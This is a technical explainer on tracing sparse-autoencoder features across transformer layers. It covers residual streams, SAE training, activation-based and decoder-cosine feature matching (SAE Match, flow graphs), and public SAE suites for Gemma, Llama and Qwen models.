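# Tracing sparse-autoencoder features across transformer layers by decoder cosine similarity

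## Sparse autoencoders, the residual stream and decoder directions

Feature flow is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. It follows a concept through the layers of a language model using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small extra network that breaks a model's internal state at one layer into thousands of separate features. A person can often tell what a feature stands for, such as weddings or the city of London. Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, which gives them a list of features for each layer but no links between the lists.

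In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, feature 13754 at layer 10 is labelled "technical terms and measurements related to particle physics", and feature 12523 at layer 20 is labelled "terms and concepts related to particle physics and the Standard Model". *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) places both in a single chain that runs through the whole model. The layer 20 feature might be the layer 10 feature carried forward, it might have developed from that feature, or a layer in between might have built it afresh. Finding out requires a property that can be compared between layers. Index numbers can't be, since each is only a position in its own layer's list. Feature flow uses the vector that each feature adds to the model's internal state when it is active.

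### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

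A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: it takes something from the stream of one token and adds it to the stream of another. The MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a plain feed-forward network) then works on each token separately. Both blocks "read" by multiplying the stream by a matrix and "write" by adding their output back. With $R_{L-1}$ for the stream that enters layer $L$, $A_L$ for the attention output and $M_L$ for the MLP output,

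$$R_L = R_{L-1} + A_L + M_L.$$

The MLP comes second, so what it reads already includes $A_L$. (Real models also rescale the vector around each block. Elhage and colleagues leave this out, because most of it folds into the neighboring weights.)

Whatever a block writes to the residual stream stays there until another block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel information by reading it and writing its negative. A direction present at layer 10 could therefore plausibly still be present at layer 20, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

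The stream also has no privileged basis. Rotating the entire space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so a single coordinate of the vector means nothing on its own. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, which feature flow compares.

SAEs are usually trained at three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream as it leaves the layer. Comparing features across all three can show whether a feature in $R_L$ was already in $R_{L-1}$ or came from one of the blocks, but only if the vectors are in the same space. The main public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), doesn't meet this condition for attention. Its attention SAEs were trained on the raw outputs of the attention heads, before the matrix that maps them into the stream. Those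 outputs have 2,048 dimensions, while the stream has 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train their own attention SAEs on the attention output just before it is added to the stream.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that directions stand for concepts. As Laptev and colleagues state it, a hidden state is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, and the length of a feature's vector encodes how strongly the feature is present. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the classic example from word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis covers all of a model's representations, and the weak version covers most of them. The weak version is easier to defend because researchers have found features that need more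 than one dimension, including circular ones.

Feature flow also relies on the idea of superposition. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has use for many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores the extra concepts in directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on synthetic data represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature occurs only rarely, though this causes some interference between the features. One symptom of superposition in real models is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading a state one coordinate at a time is not a useful way to interpret it.

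### What an SAE computes

An SAE tries to undo superposition by giving every feature a slot of its own. It takes a state $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers, expands it into $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from those:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}.$$

The first equation is the encoder, with matrix $E$ and bias $\mathbf{b}$, and the second is the decoder, with matrix $D$ and bias $\mathbf{c}$. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ holds one activation per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second equation is easier to picture as a sum:

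$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_M\mathbf{d}_M.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$, the $i$-th column of the decoder matrix $D$, is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Feature flow compares these directions between layers.

Training minimizes a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}).$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many features, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The form of $S$ depends on the choice of $\sigma$.

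Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and penalized the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). This penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as the number of active features, so it shrinks even activations that should be large. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. The SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature during training, and the penalty is the number of active features (the L0 norm). This count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. TopK has no penalty and instead keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

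Suppose four features have the values 3, 0.4, −1 and 2 before the rule applies. ReLU gives 3, 0.4, 0 and 2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for every feature gives 3, 0, 0 and 2, and TopK with $K = 1$ gives 3, 0, 0 and 0. A drawback of TopK is that it can set a feature to zero, as it does the fourth one here, merely because another is stronger at that token. He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs with TopK and afterwards replaced it with a threshold, set so that $K$ features are active on average.

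Every feature has an encoder row and a decoder column. The SAE uses the row to detect the feature: it takes the dot product of the row with the state, adds a bias, and checks whether the result is large enough. The column is the vector the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues start training with rows and columns as copies of each other, then let them diverge. Superposition is one reason they do. If two decoder directions overlap, a state that contains only the first feature will also have some component along the second. Training can tilt the second feature's row away from the first direction so that the feature doesn't activate wrongly, but tilting its column would make the reconstruction worse.

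*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) paired features from different layers of Gemma 2 and found that decoder columns alone did about as well as decoder columns and encoder rows together. Encoder rows alone gave poor matches.

The length of a decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$ is arbitrary, because doubling it and halving the activation $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues reset every column to length one after each training update, and He and colleagues rescale theirs at the end of training. Either way, the column then gives only the feature's direction, and the activation gives its strength. The order of the features is also arbitrary, since swapping features 5 and 900, along with their rows, columns, biases and thresholds, doesn't change the reconstruction. Feature 13754 at one layer and feature 12523 at another can therefore represent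 the same concept.

The dictionary is an incomplete inventory of what the model represents. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs leave some error and miss features that wider SAEs pick up, and that a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a large dictionary. A second training run on the same layer also produces a somewhat different set of features. Quality varies with depth too. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream of the model Qwen3-1.7B with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The first two layers held up well, layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero) did markedly worse, and performance recovered gradually from layer 5 on. If Gemma behaves similarly, this would complicate tracing a concept back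 to its origin, which requires passing through those early layers.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{u} = (3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (4, 3)$ have dot product $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$, and they point in nearly the same direction. Doubling $\mathbf{u}$ to $(6, 8)$ doesn't change the similarity. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has cosine similarity 0 with the perpendicular vector $(4, -3)$ and −1 with the opposite vector $(-3, -4)$. When decoder columns have length one, their cosine similarity equals their dot product.

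Whether a cosine similarity is high depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine similarity of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.02. Even the closest match among 16,384 random candidates would typically score only about 0.08. A score of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, is therefore far higher than chance would produce. Decoder directions aren't random, so this chance level is only a rough floor. Even a score well above it doesn't establish that the later layer treats the direction in the same way as the earlier one did.

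The comparison takes little compute. Scoring every feature of one 16,384-entry dictionary against every feature of another requires about 268 million dot products, which can be done in a single matrix multiplication. The method is called data-free matching because it doesn't require any text or running the model.

### The public SAEs and their labels

Until 2024, most SAE work on larger models covered a single layer, and much of it used proprietary models. Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, then provided SAEs for all three sites in every layer of the open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. The work took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

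Work on feature flow relies mostly on the smallest dictionaries for the 2B model, with $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ features each, or about seven per dimension of the stream. Each layer has SAEs at several levels of sparsity. The usual pick is the "canonical" SAE, which *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes as the one whose average number of active features is closest to 100. Across the layers of the 2B model, that average ranges from 59 to 141, so well under 1% of the dictionary is active at a typical token.

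Llama Scope, from a group centered on Fudan University, does the same for Llama-3.1-8B. It has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two sizes (roughly 32,000 and 128,000 features). The dictionaries at the fourth position are transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the MLP's output from its input. Llama Scope is mainly useful as a check on feature flow, because its model family and training rule both differ from Gemma Scope's.

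The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature. Each page shows the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and a short explanation written by a language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the general method, in which researchers collect passages that strongly activate a feature and ask a capable language model to summarize what they have in common. GPT-4o wrote the Gemma 2 labels that Balagansky and colleagues used. Researchers still use the site, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) takes feature data for six models from it.

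These labels describe when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, while the matching uses decoder columns. Agreement between two labels is therefore some independent evidence for a match, but it is fairly weak. Each label is a one-line summary of a feature's strongest activations, and two features can both have "particle physics" in their labels and still respond to different texts. Laptev and colleagues also had no labels for Llama Scope or for their own attention SAEs, so their worked examples come from the residual stream and MLP outputs of Gemma 2.

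Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, the direct successor to *Gemma Scope*, on December 19, 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again at three sites, with up to a million features per dictionary at selected layers. Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026 with residual-stream SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues described a suite that adds attention and MLP outputs for two smaller Qwen3 models. Neuronpedia also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B.

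Most of these dictionaries still cover a single layer each, and the same concept often appears in several of them. In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in training crosscoders, which are SAEs that cover several layers at once. They first tried initializing the crosscoders with concatenated single-layer dictionaries, but this produced redundant features that represented roughly the same concept at different layers. They then went through the layers in order and, for each feature they kept, removed its closest match in every later layer. They measured closeness by the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder column and the later feature's encoder row.

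## The first links between features of different layers, 2024

In October 2024, two groups published ways to link SAE features across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) links features in GPT-2 small that tend to be active on the same tokens, using 10 million tokens of text. Balagansky and colleagues applied SAE Match, a data-free method that compares SAE weights, to Gemma 2 2B. Their findings about later layers seem to conflict. Up to 80% of the features in the later layers of GPT-2 small appear or disappear from one layer to the next, but matching works best in the later layers of Gemma 2.

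### Linking features by their activations

Balcells and colleagues used public SAEs with 24,576 features for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. This gives about 300,000 features in total and more than 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. They scored each of these pairs in four ways.

The first score is the Pearson correlation, which compares the strength of two features token by token. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the activations of the earlier (upstream) and later (downstream) feature on token $t$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages, then

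$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2 \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and it is close to 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The other three scores depend only on whether a feature is active. Some features reach much higher activations than others, so Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. Let $n_u$ be the number of tokens on which the upstream feature is active, $n_d$ the number for the downstream feature, and $n_{ud}$ the number on which both are. Then

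$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u + n_d - n_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}.$$

Suppose the upstream feature is active on 100 tokens, the downstream one on 50, and both on 45. Jaccard similarity is 45/105, or 0.43, and sufficiency is 45/100, or 0.45, so by these two measures the features look only loosely related. Necessity is 45/50, or 0.9, because the downstream feature is rarely active without the upstream one.

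Sparse features make these scores noisy. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer of the 10 million tokens. When Balcells and colleagues recomputed the Pearson scores with 100 million tokens, the scores changed by only 0.00019 on average. But most pairs score close to zero with any amount of text, so this small average change is weaker evidence that the few high scores are stable.

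Balcells and colleagues say that a feature "passes through" to the next layer if at least one feature there has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with it, and "disappears" if none does. A feature "appears" if no feature in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. More than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

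One feature that does pass through concerns panic. It has a counterpart in every layer from 0 to 5, and the correlations between counterparts in adjacent layers range from 0.96 to 0.99. The labels vary more than the activations do. One describes the word "panic" itself, and another describes a sense of urgency or crisis.

The shares depend heavily on the 0.95 threshold, which came from human judgment. An experimenter looked at random pairs near a given correlation, read their GPT-3.5 labels, and decided whether the two features meant the same thing, then raised or lowered the threshold until the range was narrow. But some of the labels were wrong. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, one label is about padding and cushioning and the other is about objects with flat surfaces, although both features respond to the word "pad". Such errors would make true matches look false and push the threshold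 up, which would inflate the share of features that seem to disappear.

Balcells and colleagues also searched the network of links for communities, groups of features with many strong links among them. Many were chains with one feature per layer, and some led from a general feature to more specialized ones. A community can also mix different concepts, as in one that combines features for the names "Allen" and "Adams".

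### New features and lost ones

Some features that appear in a layer look like combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues looked for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbors at a necessity of 0.999 or more, which means that both upstream features are active in at least 99.8% of the cases where the downstream feature is. They interpret this as an approximate logical AND. A layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia has two such neighbors in layer 1, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Another layer 2 feature, for lamb, depends on a feature for sheep and similar animals and one for the word "Lamb" next to a particular suffix.

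Earlier features that each have high sufficiency for the same later feature act like the inputs to a logical OR. For example, when either of two layer 1 features, for current states and ongoing actions, is active, a layer 2 feature for the word "currently" is almost always active too. Similarly, two layer 0 features for names such as MetLife and Half-Life lead to one layer 1 feature for "Life".

These scores establish only half of each logical relationship. High necessity means that whenever the Estonia feature is active, both upstream features are too. An AND would also require the Estonia feature to be active whenever both upstream features are. All three may simply respond to the word "Estonia", in which case the model isn't combining the two upstream features.

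Balcells and colleagues tested whether features that disappear had simply been missed by the next layer's SAE. Missed features would still be in that SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the state that its features don't account for. The researchers took features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. On tokens where such a feature was active, they measured how much of the next layer's error lay along the feature's old decoder direction. If the feature had survived in the error, this amount would rise with the feature's activation. They saw no sign of this and concluded that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merge with others.

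This check uses a far stricter cutoff than the 80% figure. A feature whose best correlation is 0.9 counts as having disappeared at the 0.95 threshold, but its best match is probably too similar for the error check to include it. The check therefore supports the claim that some features disappear, but it does not confirm the overall share.

None of the four scores can establish that one feature causes another. Balcells and colleagues tested for causation by ablation, removing the upstream feature from the model's state and measuring how the downstream feature changed. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that it wouldn't affect the result. They sampled pairs across the whole range of each score, and the average effect grew with similarity for all four, most weakly for Jaccard. The links are therefore at least weak indicators of causation. The test can miss real causes, because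 if either of two upstream features is enough to activate a downstream one, removing just one of them changes nothing. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's warning that similarity can't establish causation and applies it to cosine matching.

Balcells and colleagues also tried the cosine similarity of decoder directions, and found it less useful on its own. They had expected directions to carry over through the shared stream, but they give two reasons why the measure might fail. The stream's organization could change over several layers, so that the same meaning has a different direction, and comparing weights ignores the text that passes through the model. They dropped the measure after early results and published no scores for it. They also thought that combining it with activation statistics might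 work better than using either alone.

### SAE Match

In their poster for the method, Balagansky and colleagues hypothesized that most features stay the same as the residual stream passes through the model, and that the same feature has the same vector at different layers. If both hold, the dictionaries of two neighboring layers contain largely the same features in a different order, and the task is to find the reordering.

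A reordering, or permutation, $\pi$ assigns to each feature $i$ of layer $A$ one feature $\pi(i)$ of layer $B$, and uses every feature of $B$ exactly once. SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared distance between paired decoder columns:

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i^A - \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^B\|^2.$$

Each term expands to $\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^B\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i^A \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^B$. The squared lengths add up to the same total for every permutation, so the best permutation has the largest sum of dot products. When all columns have length one, these dot products are cosine similarities.

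This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job so that the total benefit is as high as possible. Standard solvers find the best answer without trying every permutation. Researchers had already used this approach to align the weights of two separately trained networks. In their main experiments, Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights in the total.

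The pairing with the highest total similarity doesn't always give each feature its closest match. Suppose layer $A$ has features $a$ and $b$, and layer $B$ has features $p$ and $q$. Feature $a$ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with $p$ and 0.8 with $q$, while $b$ has 0.8 with $p$ and 0.1 with $q$. Pairing $a$ with $p$ and $b$ with $q$ gives a total of 1.0. Pairing $a$ with $q$ and $b$ with $p$ gives 1.6, so the solver returns that pairing, even though $a$ is closer to $p$. The solver also assigns $b$ a partner even if layer $B$ contains nothing like it.

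### Folding

Gemma Scope's decoder columns all have length one, but its JumpReLU thresholds partly indicate how strong a feature usually is. Lieberum and colleagues divided the states at each layer by a constant before training, to standardize their size, and multiplied the thresholds by the same constant afterwards. States tend to grow with depth, and so do the thresholds.

Balagansky and colleagues move this information into the weights, a step they call folding. For a feature with threshold $\theta_i$, encoder row $\mathbf{e}_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$, the new values are

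$$\mathbf{e}_i' = \frac{\mathbf{e}_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i' = \theta_i \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1.$$

For example, a feature with decoder column (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 5 adds 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.2, 9.6) to the reconstruction on a token where its activation is 12. After folding, the column is (3, 4) and the activation is 12/5 = 2.4, so the feature still adds 2.4 × (3, 4) = (7.2, 9.6). Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged but increases the column's length from 1 to 5.

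The reason they give is that folded columns reflect the actual size of the states at each layer, so the distances between them are more meaningful. The algebra points to a somewhat different effect. With folded columns, the best permutation is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_i \theta_i^A\, \theta_{\pi(i)}^B \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^A, \mathbf{d}_{\pi(i)}^B).$$

If every threshold in layer $B$ doubled, this sum would double for every permutation, so the best permutation would stay the same. The general growth of the states therefore doesn't affect a match based on decoder columns. Variation in thresholds within a layer does, because features with high thresholds contribute more to the sum after folding. Folding also makes the encoder distances smaller and the decoder distances larger. Since encoder rows alone match poorly, the greater weight on the decoder could be part of why folding helps.

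Balagansky and colleagues offer two main comparisons in favor of folding. In the first, matching with folded weights gives a lower squared error on the folded scale than matching without them. This is expected, because folded matching minimizes the error on that scale. The second comparison is better evidence. They had GPT-4o mini classify pairs of matched features, based on their labels, as having the same meaning, possibly the same meaning, or different meanings, and the classifications were more favorable with folding. Matched features were also active together more often with folding, and this measure doesn't depend on labels.

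### Results on Gemma 2

In the first layers, GPT-4o mini judged almost none of the matched pairs to be the same, but the number began to rise after layer 10. How often matched features were active together followed a similar pattern but never fell to zero, so even the early matches had some predictive value. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe in a one-line label.

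Their main explanation for the poor matches, however, is unequal sparsity. The canonical SAEs for layers 0 to 4 average 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 active features per token. A one-to-one match between a dictionary with 141 active features and one with 59 can't work well, because many of the 141 have no active partner. When they chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's state considerably better. But unequal sparsity can't be the full explanation, because the average stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, and the matches are still poor until about layer 10.

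Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 20 and 21 using five SAEs of different sparsity and found that reconstruction of the next state was best with about 70 active features. With fewer, the SAE itself reconstructs the state poorly, while with more than 100, the features become harder to match correctly and the mismatched ones add noise.

To see how long features last, they compared the label of each feature in layers 10, 12 and 20 with the labels of its matches in all later layers. Similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. They found matches either by solving the assignment problem directly for each pair of layers or by chaining the permutations between neighboring layers. For example, if feature 7 at layer 10 matches feature 12 at layer 11, and that matches feature 3 at layer 12, the chain links feature 7 to feature 3 without comparing layers 10 and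 12. Chaining worked for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but its matches diverged from the direct ones over longer distances. Errors add up along a chain. If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten steps would be entirely right about 35% of the time.

The layer-skipping test uses the matches to stand in for a layer of the model. It encodes the state at layer $t$ with that layer's SAE, moves each activation to the matched feature of layer $t+1$, and decodes with the SAE of layer $t+1$:

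$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(E_t\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}_t), \qquad f'_{\pi(i)} = f_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1} = D_{t+1}\mathbf{f}' + \mathbf{c}_{t+1}.$$

The model then continues from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1}$ as though the layer in between had run. From layer 10 on, this made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. The loss was smallest on ordinary web text, and quality dropped at the last layer on computer code.

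Balagansky and colleagues also ran a simpler version with no matching, in which they reconstructed the state with layer $t$'s own SAE and used the result directly as the state for layer $t+1$. Matching did about as well as this in later layers and worse in early ones. Most of matching's success therefore comes from how little a single late layer changes the stream. The result shows that many matched decoder columns are close to interchangeable, since a wrong permutation would scramble the state, but it is weaker evidence that matching captures anything the layer does.

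### Why the two studies disagree about later layers

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group accepts as a match. Two features from layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small have nearly identical labels, about words for seriousness and urgency, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.49, which means that they are active together on about half of the tokens where either one is active. A language model that saw only the labels would almost certainly classify them as the same. A correlation threshold of 0.95 is much stricter and rejects closely related features as well as unrelated ones. For example, it rejects a pair from layers 9 and 10 with a correlation of 0.83, in which one feature responds to places in British Columbia and the other to places with abbreviated state names.

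The models also differ in depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so the five layers over which features persist in Gemma 2 are about a fifth of its depth, equivalent to just over two layers of GPT-2 small. Model size may matter independently of the number of layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the states from every layer of a model, so that the same feature could be active at any layer. Working mainly with Pythia models of several sizes, they found that in larger models, states in adjacent layers were more alike and features were active across more layers.

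The study by Lawson and colleagues also suggests that both groups could be right. Over a large sample of text, it found most features active at several layers. On any single token, however, a feature was often active at just one layer, which could vary from token to token. Such a feature's direction would appear in the dictionaries of many layers, so a comparison of weights would find it. But its activations in neighboring layers would correlate poorly, so it would fail the test that Balcells and colleagues used. These were TopK SAEs with $K = 32$, so some features may have been inactive at a layer only because 32 others had larger activations.

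GPT-2 small has its highest share of stable features in the early layers, while Gemma 2 has its worst matches there. Many of the early GPT-2 features in the published examples respond to a single word or part of a word, such as "panic", "pad" or "ria". This may explain their stability, since two features that detect the same word will correlate almost perfectly. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* supports this explanation. Among its matched pairs from different layers, the most similar pairs had an average label similarity of 0.682, against 0.157 for the least similar, and were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt". In Gemma 2, uneven sparsity and poor labels would both lower the early scores, even if the features were stable.

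SAE Match has no category for a feature that appears or disappears. It pairs the 16,384 features of one layer one-to-one with the 16,384 of the next, so a feature with no real counterpart still gets a partner, and the only signs of the mismatch are a large distance or labels that disagree. Later layers match better than earlier ones, but many of their features may still have no true match. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't fit a one-to-one scheme. The 2025 flow-graph method, which comes partly from the same group, drops that requirement and links each feature to the earlier-layer feature with the highest cosine similarity.

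## How the 2025 method builds a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues posted their method in February 2025 and presented it at ICML that July. The method starts from one feature in the residual stream and finds the feature most similar to it in each of the three places the original could have come from: the residual stream one layer earlier, the MLP output and the attention output. Repeating this search from layer to layer produces the flow graph.

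### One step of the search

Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the decoder direction of the target feature in the SAE for $R_L$, the residual stream after layer $L$. Because $R_L = R_{L-1} + A_L + M_L$, everything in $R_L$ came from one or more of these three terms. Laptev and colleagues therefore compare $\mathbf{f}$ with every decoder column of the SAEs for $R_{L-1}$, $M_L$ and $A_L$.

All columns must have length one before the comparison, as Gemma Scope's already do. Otherwise a column could have the largest dot product just because it is long. If the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the column (5, 0, 0) has a dot product of 3 with it, while an exact copy of the target has a dot product of 1.

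For an SAE at point $P$ with columns $\mathbf{d}_k^{(P)}$, the match and its score are

$$j = \arg\max_k\; \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{d}_k^{(P)}, \qquad s^{(P)} = \max_k\; \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{d}_k^{(P)}.$$

Feature $j$ is the target's predecessor at $P$, and $s^{(P)}$ is the cosine similarity between the two. Each step gives three predecessors, with scores $s^{(R)}$ for the previous residual stream, $s^{(M)}$ for the MLP output and $s^{(A)}$ for the attention output.

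The formula takes the highest cosine, so it ignores strongly negative ones. SAE activations are never negative, so an MLP feature that cancels the target must point in the opposite direction, with a cosine near −1. Laptev and colleagues treat a high $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ as a sign of a simple circuit, in which a block adds or removes features in a mostly linear way, but a high score can reveal only additions.

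### Four readings of the scores

Laptev and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- **Translated:** $s^{(R)}$ is high and the other two scores are low. The feature probably existed in $R_{L-1}$ and passed through the layer.
- **Processed:** $s^{(R)}$ is high, and so is $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$. The MLP or attention block probably worked on a feature that was already there.
- **Newborn:** $s^{(R)}$ is low, but $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is high. The block may have created the feature.
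- **Unexplained:** all three scores are low, and the closest match alone can't account for the feature.

Take the target (0.6, 0.8, 0) again, and suppose that the previous residual stream has a single feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and the MLP output a single feature with direction (0, 1, 0). Leave attention out. Then

$$s^{(R)} = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad s^{(M)} = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 0.8.$$

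If anything above 0.5 counts as high, the target is a processed feature. Here that reading is exactly right, since the target equals 0.6 times the residual direction plus 0.8 times the MLP direction. Pointing one or both of the source features along the third axis, where the target has no component, gives the other three readings:

| Residual direction | MLP direction | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ | Reading |
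|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | processed |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | translated |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | newborn |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | unexplained |

The second row shows how loose the readings can be. The squared cosine is the share of the target's squared length that lies along the matched direction, so a cosine of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of it. The feature still counts as translated, even though the other 64% has no source in either dictionary.

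If the residual and MLP directions are perpendicular, as in the first row, the squares of the two scores add up to at most 1, so the scores can't both exceed about 0.71. When both are higher than that, the two directions overlap, and the MLP is probably strengthening something already in the residual stream.

A feature can have sources even when its cosine scores are low. For example, a target made in equal parts from nine perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/3 with each of them. Cosine similarity also ignores activations, so a high score doesn't show how much a source contributes on a particular token. Lieberum and colleagues note that the output of one MLP or attention block is typically a small fraction of the residual stream. An MLP feature can therefore match the target's direction perfectly and still add little to the target's strength.

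### Why many-to-one matching replaces a permutation

The same search can run for all features at once. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the decoder matrices of two SAEs. The product $D_A^\top D_B$ is a table of cosine similarities, with a row for each feature of $A$ and a column for each feature of $B$. Laptev and colleagues turn it into a transition matrix:

$$T^{(A \to B)} = \mathbf{1}_{x>0}\left(\mathrm{top}_k\left(D_A^\top D_B\right)\right).$$

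The $\mathrm{top}_k$ operation keeps the $k$ largest entries in each row and sets the rest to zero. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{x>0}$ then replaces every positive entry with 1. With $k = 1$, each row contains a single 1, which marks the closest match.

SAE Match produces a permutation matrix, which also has exactly one 1 in every column. Top-1 matching doesn't have that restriction, so several features of $A$ can share a match and some features of $B$ can have none. In the earlier example with four features, $p$ was the closest match for both $a$ and $b$, so top-1 matching sends both to $p$, while the best permutation sent $a$ to $q$ so that $b$ could be matched to $p$.

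Top-1 matching ($k = 1$) suits a broad feature that splits into two narrower ones at the next layer, because both narrower features can link back to it. When two residual features merge into one, linking the merged feature to both requires $k$ of at least 2, since $k = 1$ keeps only the closer match. Laptev and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$. Top-1 matching also works for dictionaries of different sizes, which can't be paired one-to-one.

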